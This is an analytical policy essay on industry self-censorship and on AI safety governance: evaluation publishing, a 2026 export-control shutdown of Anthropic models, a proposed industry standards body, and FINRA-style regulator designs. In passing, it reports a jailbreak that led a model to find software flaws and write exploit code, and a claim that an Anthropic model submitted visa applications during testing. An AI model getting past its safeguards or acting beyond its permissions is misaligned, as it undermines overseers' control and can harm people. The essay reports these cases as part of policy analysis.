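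The government didn't order any of this, and the boycott may have frightened the studios more than Congress did. The studios also had a commercial reason to prefer one national code to making different cuts for each state. The Code is good evidence that industries censor themselves under political threat, but it's hard to tell from it how much of the censorship the threat caused. The Supreme Court gave films constitutional protection in 1952, but the studios didn't replace the Code with age ratings until 1968, so a private code can long outlast the legal threat that produced it.

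The political threat to comic books was more immediate. A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings in the spring of 1954 on whether crime and horror comics made children delinquent. Publishers formed an association that September and adopted the Comics Code in October. The association's office reviewed comics before publication, and many wholesalers refused to carry any without its seal. In 1955 the subcommittee rejected government censorship as contrary to a free press, but warned that other means would be found if the industry's own efforts failed.

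Congress would have had difficulty passing the Code as a law. In 1948 the Supreme Court had struck down a New York ban on magazines full of crime and bloodshed because it was too vague. The Code also restricted viewpoint, by forbidding comics to show police, judges and officials in a way that encouraged disrespect for authority. In one case the Code's administrator objected to a story against racial segregation because the astronaut in the last panel was black. The publisher, William Gaines, threatened to make the objection public and printed the story unchanged in 1956.

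A private code can also obstruct the government. In 1971 the federal health department asked Marvel Comics for a story warning about drugs. The Comics Code office refused its seal because the Code didn't allow comics to mention drugs. Marvel published the Spider-Man issues without the seal and shops sold them anyway, which suggests that the seal had lost much of its power by then. The industry relaxed the rule afterwards.

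### Britain's Press Recognition Panel

Britain tried to supervise press regulators without giving ministers control over newspapers. After journalists were found to have hacked people's phones, a public inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson recommended in 2012 that an independent body check whether the press was regulating itself properly. A royal charter created the Press Recognition Panel, which began work in November 2014. The panel decides only whether a regulator that applies for recognition meets the charter's standards, and doesn't regulate newspapers or hear complaints about articles.

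Ministers don't appoint the Panel's board, and serving politicians and editors can't sit on it. A recognised regulator must have a majority of independent members. It can require corrections and fine a publisher up to £1 million, but it can't prevent publication. Changing the charter requires the Panel's board to agree unanimously and a two-thirds vote in each house of Parliament. These protections are much stronger than those FINRA has against the SEC.

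Most national newspapers still refused to take part. They argued that politicians had written the standards and could tighten them later. They also objected to section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which could have made a publisher outside a recognised regulator pay both sides' legal costs even if it won. A small newspaper might have dropped a true story rather than take that risk.

Supporters replied that the charter only provides for checks on the regulator's independence and procedures, and that Parliament could pass a censorship law with or without it. They defended section 40 as a way to help people who couldn't afford to sue a newspaper, since recognised regulators must offer cheap arbitration. Their reply about the charter is fairly persuasive, but their defence of section 40 is weaker, because making a publisher pay legal costs even when it wins goes well beyond offering a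 benefit for joining a recognised regulator.

Ministers never brought section 40 into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. The Panel recognised one regulator, Impress, in October 2016, but its members are mostly small publishers. Most large newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which has never sought recognition. The design kept ministers out of editorial decisions, but once the pressure to join was gone, it had little effect on the newspapers whose conduct led to the inquiry.

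### A nurse's complaint on Facebook

Professional bodies can punish members' speech without an official asking them to. Carolyn Strom, a nurse in Saskatchewan, Canada, was on maternity leave in 2015 when she criticised her late grandfather's nursing-home care on Facebook. Staff at the home complained, and the Saskatchewan Registered Nurses' Association found her guilty of professional misconduct and ordered her to pay a $1,000 fine and $25,000 in costs.

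The province's Court of Appeal overturned the decision in October 2020, finding that it unjustifiably limited her freedom of expression. The association had treated criticism of colleagues as harm to the profession's reputation and given too little weight to the value of nurses speaking publicly about poor care. No minister had asked for the punishment, so it looks like professional self-protection. It was also censorship, because the association used disciplinary powers that the legislature had given it.

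In 2022 Ontario's psychology regulator ordered Jordan Peterson, a psychologist and commentator, to take coaching on his public statements or face a possible misconduct charge. The complaints concerned his remarks on a podcast and in social media posts, several of which insulted people by name. An Ontario court upheld the order in 2023, and Canada's Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2024. The regulator said it was addressing his manner and not his politics. That distinction is legitimate, but to tell whether the regulator followed it, one would need to know how it treats equally rude psychologists with other opinions.

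### Who can publish an AI safety evaluation?

The American and British institutes that test AI models are parts of government, so they have no private board that could insist on publishing an unwelcome result. The AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's science and technology department. In a policy issued in February 2024, under its earlier name, it planned to keep its methods confidential and publish only selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. Withholding methods makes sense if developers could use them to train a model to pass the tests. But "sensitive" could cover embarrassing results as well as attack code, and the policy gave no outsider the power to decide whether withheld information was dangerous or only embarrassing.

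The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before and after release, but it didn't publish the texts with the announcement, so the public couldn't tell whether a developer could delay or edit the institute's findings. The institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The gap might reflect only the time needed to write up the evaluation.

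Private evaluators can face restrictions from the developer instead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed that its 2025 report on GPT-5 needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. This requirement can protect trade secrets, but it also lets the company influence criticism of itself. If OpenAI used it to remove an accurate finding for its own benefit, that would be capture rather than censorship.

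The best-documented case of an unpublished government finding comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the American institute. In October 2024 NIST helped run an exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that NIST never published the resulting report. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, this was anticipatory compliance, with officials suppressing useful findings before anyone in the new administration asked them to. But the sources are anonymous, and agencies also shelve reports for routine reasons.

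The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to AI risk. It also called for tests of whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. The tests may be worthwhile, since China requires its models to follow the Party line. The proposed deletions are harder to justify as protecting secrets or correcting errors, because they single out subjects rather than mistakes. But a government may normally choose what its own guidance covers, so this isn't censorship of a private body. It would be censorship if officials used threats to make a private standard-setter delete the same references.

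### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which makes viewpoint a condition of some federal purchases of AI. Agencies may buy only large language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

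The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma and lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as examples of the problem. It names no dogma of the right, even though its principles sound even-handed. An official who applied the order literally could treat a model's disputed statement about racism as a breach while accepting an equally disputed statement from the other side.

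The order covers only models the government buys, and it expresses reluctance to regulate those sold to others. A government can generally choose the products it uses, and wanting a neutral research assistant is reasonable. December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office relies largely on documents about how a model works and on ways for users to report problems. Federal contracts must also let an agency charge the developer for the cost of removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the developer broke the principles and didn't fix the problem.

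Courts would probably be less tolerant if an agency used the order to punish what a developer says or sells elsewhere. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) involved a rubbish collector who had criticised the county that hired him. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts because of their political speech. A developer could try to use this protection if an agency rejected a compliant government model because the developer's public version gave answers officials disliked.

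The contract conditions are documented. The larger fear is that the order will lead developers to change the models everyone uses, because maintaining a separate government version costs money and annoying a large customer is risky. A change in a model's answers after July 2025 wouldn't by itself prove that the order caused it, because developers had already been trying to reduce political bias and some users wanted the same changes as the government.

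## What safety bodies do frontier AI developers have now, and who directs them?

As of early December 2026, no private body in the United States has the kind of legal power over frontier developers that FINRA has over brokers. The developers have a voluntary association, the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them plan a more demanding one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The government has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also relies on companies to cooperate. In China, leading developers have made safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to a ministry.

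| | Who pays? | Who chooses its leaders? | What can it compel? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Nothing its members haven't agreed to | Its members |
| CAISI | Congress | The Commerce Department | Nothing, since testing is voluntary | The commerce secretary and the president |
| SAFA (planned) | Not announced | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so far | Not settled | No agency, under the reported plan |
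| AI Industry Alliance | Unclear | Members have a council, but a ministry's research institute runs the secretariat | Nothing by itself | The ministry, in practice |

The Commerce Department, not any of these bodies, took the most forceful action of 2026 when it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### The Forum and the government's testers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and managing their risks. Its members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. xAI hadn't joined by July 2026, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site.

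The Forum can't make a member delay a model or publish a test result. An expelled member would lose access to some shared information and face some embarrassment, much as a company expelled from the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme would have. The government has no formal authority over the Forum, but it hardly needs any, because an official who wanted to change the Forum's guidance could call its members.

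The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and had it focus more on national security and American competitiveness. It tests models that companies choose to share and has no power to stop a release.

CAISI also tests foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than American ones and much easier to hijack. Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings are plausible, since other researchers had also found DeepSeek's safeguards weak. But Lutnick, a cabinet member, can set CAISI's priorities and announce its results, which gives him a great deal of control over it, and CAISI has no outside board that could object.

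### China's AI Industry Alliance

Chinese companies and research institutes formed the AI Industry Alliance in 2017 under the guidance of several government departments. A research institute of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs its secretariat. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the Alliance's safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and tell the public more about what their models can and can't do.

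Western developers have made similar promises. The Alliance has no legal power to punish a company that breaks its commitments, but the Chinese state has power over these companies through other channels. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register the service's algorithm with the internet regulator. A company that neglected its commitments would disappoint people who work closely with its regulators.

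The Alliance is therefore close to an association run by the state, although companies don't have to join. Its commitments may still be useful, for instance to an engineer who wants time to test a model properly. There would be stronger evidence of autonomy if the Alliance had published a report that embarrassed a company the government favoured, or had publicly opposed a ministry's rule, but it isn't known to have done either. The lack of such cases is weaker evidence of control than the apparent retaliation against the Beijing lawyers, because nobody is known to have challenged the Alliance so openly.

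### The order that shut down Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on vetting the most advanced AI models for national security risks. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* describes a voluntary system in which the government could examine a model for up to a month before its release. The following week Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5 but added safeguards against uses such as hacking.

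On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Many customers reach such models through other companies' software, so blocking only foreigners would have been very difficult. A law firm's analysis in the National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security.

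Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that this had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. No developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. TechCentral's account is somewhat more serious. It reports that Amazon researchers found the technique and that in one case the model wrote code to exploit a flaw.

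If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, the government treated two companies differently over the same behaviour. It may have had a good reason, since Fable 5's safeguards restricted an unusually capable model, and a technique that revealed minor flaws at first might have led to worse ones later. But because the government didn't publish its reasons, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was being careful or unfair.

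Cooperating with the government before the launch hadn't protected Anthropic either. The company said that its own staff, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

The procedure was also much less demanding than the one for rewriting a FINRA rule, which requires the SEC to publish the proposed text and its reasons and hear arguments. Commerce can impose some export restrictions by sending a company a letter. Its controls are usually based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts these decisions from the ordinary statute for challenging agencies in court, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim.

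Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic complained that the negotiation had no rules or playbook.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It later gave members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and able to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than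 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

The Fable 5 directive would probably have failed under such a law, at least if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right. The company wrote a test that suits it, and a government worried about an unfamiliar danger might reasonably want to act on less evidence. But officials would have had to explain their decision in order to persuade a judge.

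### The changes to Sol

OpenAI's dispute with the government is much less well documented. In July the Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook wrote that the company had made "significant changes" to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. They don't say what OpenAI changed or which officials asked for the changes. Like Anthropic, OpenAI objected that the government's response was excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

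Sol's case is probably more typical of pressure on developers than Fable 5's, because a request needs no legal authority and a company can carry it out before the public sees the product. If the request came after 12 June, OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a competitor. The changes may have made Sol safer, but its users can't tell which of its limits came from OpenAI and which from the government, so they can't judge whether officials asked for anything improper.

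### SAFA and the message from the White House

Both companies wanted a more predictable system after these interventions. By mid-July the administration was considering a regulator modelled on FINRA, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a similar body. The White House reportedly drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the order stalled.

The technology publication The Information reported on the draft order, citing unnamed people. Two summaries of its report differ on why the order failed. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft didn't win enough support within the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. These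 explanations could both be true, since the two executives might well have influenced officials who already had doubts.

According to the same unnamed sources, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. If this account is accurate, the three companies were free to write the first draft, but they had a reason to avoid anything the White House would dislike because they had wanted official backing from the start. The White House may simply have wanted to avoid choosing between rival companies with the midterm elections approaching.

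OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They said the body was provisionally named SAFA and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

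SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the job, but 李 reports that they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. Running its own tests would give SAFA more autonomy, because it could contradict a developer or the government with its own evidence. If it only wrote standards, it would have to rely on results that others chose to share.

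The people discussed for senior posts came from both political parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI until the end of June; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; Condoleezza Rice, a Republican former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI.

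李 reports that some of these people had not been approached, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar. The list suggests that the companies want a body that could survive a change of administration. It also shows how hard it is to find qualified people without ties to either side. Christiano has formal connections with both a company SAFA would assess and the government centre whose work it might duplicate. SAFA would need clear rules about when he should step aside, though these connections don't mean he would favour either one.

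The companies also have to decide who must take part. SAFA would set the criteria for which models need evaluation, and its founders expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round but apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with those labs, but the concern is reasonable because the founders could set requirements that they already meet and smaller rivals can't afford.

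American antitrust law may restrain them. SAFA would have no supervisor, so it couldn't claim the antitrust protection that the SEC's supervision gave the New York Stock Exchange. Its founders might therefore want an agency to approve their standards, even if they would otherwise prefer to be left alone.

Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are unsettled. Unless companies have to join, SAFA will be closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA. By early December the founders don't appear to have announced a launch or published a charter or membership list. Their reported timetable runs into 2027, so this isn't yet a sign that the plan has failed.

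### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and sets out a four-point plan focused on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

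A few days later the government created an AI task force to deal with the companies, and Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC in charge of it, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. In its first action, the task force soon told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces this order to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

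The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work that ends around 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

On 3 December the task force met the accord's signatories and set dates for several of their promises, according to a White House statement summarized by Reuters and carried by the broadcaster CNA.

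| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

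Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft" to it. The deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, but the published terms don't include a common audit standard or a penalty for failing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline with a lenient auditor and low minimum standards.

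### How a voluntary pledge gives the government influence

A company may keep a voluntary pledge because it worries about what the government could do to it through its other powers. Suppose, using invented dollar figures, that officials ask a developer to postpone a feature, which would cost it $15 million. The developer loses $10 million for every day that its main model is unavailable, so a shutdown of 18 days, the time between the Fable 5 directive and its withdrawal, would cost it $180 million. It can expect to save money by agreeing if it thinks that refusing would raise the chance of such a shutdown by more than one in twelve. Officials may therefore not have to mention export controls to get the developer to agree.

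After the Fable 5 shutdown, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, similarly warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company that became inconvenient, TechCentral reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have another reason to stay on good terms with officials, because both are considering going public and the SEC would have to review their filings.

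The accord makes this kind of influence easier to use because it gives officials a reason to meet the companies regularly and a list of promises to ask about. If five signatories have hired auditors by the deadline, the sixth will have to explain why it has not.

The FTC might be able to enforce parts of the accord. It can sue companies that deceive their customers, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could make a similar argument against a developer that advertised that it followed the accord but had never hired an auditor. A promise made only to the White House would be harder to enforce, because the FTC would have to show that it misled customers. The FTC's chairman also helps run the task force, so the companies may find it hard to tell a friendly question from a legal warning.

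The companies may gain influence over the government too. A visible pledge can persuade Congress that a stricter law is unnecessary, and the companies helped decide how demanding the pledge would be. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, an industry under threat does just enough to keep the government out. If the audits are weak and officials praise them anyway, that would be better evidence of capture than of government control.

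Meeting the deadlines won't prove much about the accord's effect. Anthropic had already promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so it might have hired an auditor without the accord. Meta is a more useful case because Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. The accord's internal controls fit that view fairly well, but an outside auditor goes further. If Meta had no plans for one before 29 September and then hired one by the end of the year, the accord would be a likely cause.

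Documents could provide stronger evidence if they showed that a company had decided to release a model, heard from the task force and then changed its mind without any new test result. It would also be revealing if a company missed a deadline and then faced export controls over a fault that officials tolerated in its competitors.

Influence over what companies say about risk would be more worrying than influence over their procedures. After the 3 December meeting, the White House said that officials and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies bearing on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, are not an immediate and widespread threat. This may well be true, and saying so could prevent needless alarm. Nothing public suggests that a company disagreed. But the White House was announcing that the companies shared its view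 of their own discoveries. The companies' technical reports from before the meeting would show whether they already held that view.

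## Would a FINRA-style body for AI keep its autonomy?

The most detailed plan so far for a FINRA-style AI regulator, published by Thomas in July 2026, would give it less formal autonomy than FINRA has. The plan would let a government agency approve the private body's budget and veto candidates for its board, powers the SEC does not have over FINRA. The board could still make it slow and awkward for the agency to get what it wants. No such body exists yet, and a White House attempt to create one stalled.

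### Four plans for a supervised body

In April, Thomas wanted Congress to create a new agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulatory body. Each member company would pay fees and have a seat on the board. By July he preferred elected industry seats, because an elected governor would find it harder to push rules that help a single firm. He also wanted the supervisor to sit in the Commerce Department and grow out of part of CAISI. He reasoned that after *Slaughter* the president can control any agency, so formal independence is no longer a reason to choose one over another.

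Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, but is vague about who would control it. It lists FINRA, the PCAOB and the American Medical Association among its models, but the SEC appoints the PCAOB's whole board, while doctors don't have to join the American Medical Association. At first, developers would only attest before a release that they had followed their own safety frameworks, and outside auditors would check this once a year. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary.

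Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a body that would review models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily until the tests proved reliable. After that, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were ready or that a slowdown was necessary.

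The plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop would put the body under the SEC. Eastland and Cook reported that the plan would give Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-driven hacking, a role in setting the standards alongside AI companies.

| | Thomas (July) | Google | Hassabis | Treasury-backed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | New agency inside Commerce | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, but not named | SEC |
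| Board | Independent majority, with elected industry governors | Independent and industry directors, in no stated ratio | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
| Money | Levy on companies that supply computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Who approves rules? | The supervisor, which can also edit them | Government has the "ultimate veto" | Not stated | Unclear |
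| Who can block a release? | The body, through compulsory tests | Nobody at first | Nobody at first, later the body | Unclear |

### Anthropic's federal agency

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed the main alternative, which would put a government agency in charge and have no self-regulatory body. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested supervising AI the way the FAA supervises aviation, according to SiliconANGLE. Quartz (2026) reports that he also compared AI to cars and medicines, which must meet binding safety rules.

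Under Anthropic's framework, large developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would then examine the models and publish a review, which could criticise the report or the developer's behaviour. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking.

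Anthropic offers several ways to stop a dangerous model without insisting on any of them. In one, the agency could act only if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased, or given too little time or access, or if the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court for these remedies, forbid it to rely on its own opinion of the risk, and require it to treat similar models alike.

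This framework relies on evaluators and judges rather than a board for independence. It protects an unpopular developer quite well, because officials could punish it only for one of the listed violations. It does less about a developer that officials want to spare, because nothing in it requires the agency to act. The evaluator's review would at least be public. Under Google's plan, final audit reports would go to the FARO in confidence, so that private body could know more about a dangerous model than the public does and have no duty to tell anyone.

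The companies still agree on a good deal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all want outside testing before release and a body that can limit access to dangerous models.

### One cyber test, from draft to release

A rule might require every developer to have each new model attempt 100 simulated attacks on a copy of a hospital's network before release. If the model broke in more than five times with its safeguards on, the developer would have to improve the safeguards and repeat the test. The rule and its numbers are invented, but the procedure comes from Thomas's July article, except where noted.

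The supervising agency asks the private body for a rule and sets a deadline. Technical staff draft it with help from engineers on loan from member companies. Suppose the board has 13 governors, five from industry and eight independent, which fits Thomas's advice that the independents should outnumber industry by two or three. The board approves the draft and sends it to the agency, which can accept it, send it back or edit it. If the body produces nothing adequate by the deadline, the agency can write the rule itself.

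The body's enforcement staff, who work separately from the test's designers, then check each new model. A company that disputes a result can negotiate, ask for a formal decision, and appeal to the board, the agency and finally a federal court. Thomas expects the body to handle lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the agency to handle large fines and suspensions of released models. In April, however, he gave the body itself the power to suspend a model.

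Neither article settles whether a model must stay off the market during an appeal. When rivals release new models every few months, a long appeal could hurt a developer nearly as much as a ban. A court might also object, as the D.C. Circuit did when FINRA tried to expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case. The Cato Institute suggests setting fixed deadlines for agency review and allowing the release of some models under temporary safeguards in the meantime. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes a federal licensing plan that would also limit delay, by treating an audit as approved after a set time.

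### When the supervisor has a favourite

Now suppose a developer called Alder is on good terms with the president. Its new model breaks into the hospital 12 times out of 100, and the head of the supervising agency wants it released.

The agency could raise the limit from five simulated break-ins to 15. Thomas's statute would guard against this fairly well by confining the agency's edits to listed subjects, making it give reasons and letting a court review the dispute. The court would probably reject an exemption for Alder alone, but it might uphold a higher limit for everyone if the agency had a plausible technical argument, because judges are reluctant to decide how many break-ins are too many.

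An appeal would be easier. If Alder asked the agency to overturn the result and the agency agreed, Alder would have no reason to go to court. Thomas doesn't give the private body a right to sue, and it might not have one otherwise. In 2005 a federal appeals court refused to let NASD, FINRA's predecessor, challenge an SEC decision that had overturned one of NASD's penalties. A competitor or a hospital could try to sue, but it would have to show that the release was likely to harm it.

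Alder might also release the model without waiting for an appeal. The private body could demand more tests, but if it left suspensions to the agency, the model would stay on sale.

An official could instead call the body before the result is final. Under Thomas's design, only the board can remove its members, so they could refuse the official without losing their seats. The staff would still know that the same agency approves their budget. Thomas wants the statute to set a minimum and a maximum for the levy that funds the body. This would protect its total income, but the agency could still cut the money for cyber tests, much as the FTC can alter any line of the Horseracing Authority's budget.

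### When a member has a rival

In this version the agency is neutral, and Alder is simply the largest developer. Alder runs its models on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off suspicious customers. Its rival Birch makes open-weight models, which customers can download and run anywhere. Alder wants the hospital test to count only safeguards on the developer's servers. Birch would then fail even if it had trained its model to refuse most attacks.

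Alder's best opportunity to slant a test comes during drafting, because its engineers are among those on loan and few outsiders can spot the slant. It could also present the change as a routine update. In Thomas's April version, small changes to tests take effect at once, although the agency can suspend them.

The board is a stronger obstacle. Even with all five industry governors on its side, Alder would need the votes of two independents. Other members might also worry that the next slanted test would target them. But some likely members own stakes in others, as Google and Amazon do in Anthropic and Microsoft does in OpenAI. Thomas himself warns that such holdings could create voting blocs.

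Alder could do more over several years through appointments. Under Thomas's plan, an independent candidate needs majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independents. Three of the five industry governors could therefore block anyone. If independents serve staggered five-year terms, four of their eight seats could fall vacant within two years, leaving four independents and five industry governors. Congress could prevent this by keeping governors in office until their successors take office, but Thomas doesn't mention such a rule.

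If the board adopts Alder's test, Birch has to persuade the agency to reject it or to accept any safeguard that works. Antitrust law would help Birch less than usual under Thomas's proposal, which makes an exception for companies that coordinate on safety. Birch's best protection is the agency's power over rules, the same power that was a danger when the agency favoured Alder. The president may well favour a large developer too, which would leave Birch with only the independent governors and the courts.

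### How much independence does the board supply?

The board gives the private body some independence, but Thomas overstates this when he says independence comes from the board and not the supervisor. The supervising agency would approve rules and budgets, hear appeals, decide which companies must join, and examine and punish the body itself. A board that wanted to resist the agency on one of these matters would have to consider the agency's power over the others.

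The agency's veto over candidates could also gradually weaken the board's independence. With eight independent seats and five-year terms, six or seven would come up for appointment during a single presidential term. Evenly staggered ten-year terms would cut this to three or four. Thomas asks only for terms longer than four years. The agency could also leave seats empty by vetoing every candidate and so end the independent majority, as the industry governors could.

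Still, a veto is much weaker than a power to appoint. The president could keep out critics but couldn't install loyalists unless the industry governors and the sitting independents also accepted them. Thomas says in one passage that the agency would "confirm the board", but in another that it could veto candidates and wouldn't need to confirm them. If the agency had to confirm each candidate, it could block people by doing nothing. To veto someone, it would have to act, and the statute could require it to publish a reason.

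CAISI's recent history suggests that an administration might use the veto politically. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to run the centre, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months and gave no reason. The concern about Burns's conflict of interest may have been genuine, but an agency could give the same reason for rejecting almost anyone who has worked at a leading developer.

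Security clearances would give the government another way to influence appointments. Staff need them to test for some cyber and biological dangers, and courts rarely overturn denials. A governor without a clearance might keep the seat but be unable to read the most important test results.

Thomas also doesn't say whether the body could publish a finding the agency disliked. A right to publish would help in the Alder case. The board can't stop the agency from overturning the result, but with that right it could tell the public that the model had broken into the hospital 12 times.

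A FINRA-style body for AI might be weakest at the start. According to *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on private AI governance, antitrust law is the main limit on what self-regulatory bodies can do without a statute. Thomas suggests that the president could get around this limit by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from developers that ignored the standards. Such a body could begin work quickly, but its legal protection would depend on the administration, and no statute would guarantee its income or its governors' terms.

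### Is it constitutional, and would it stay private?

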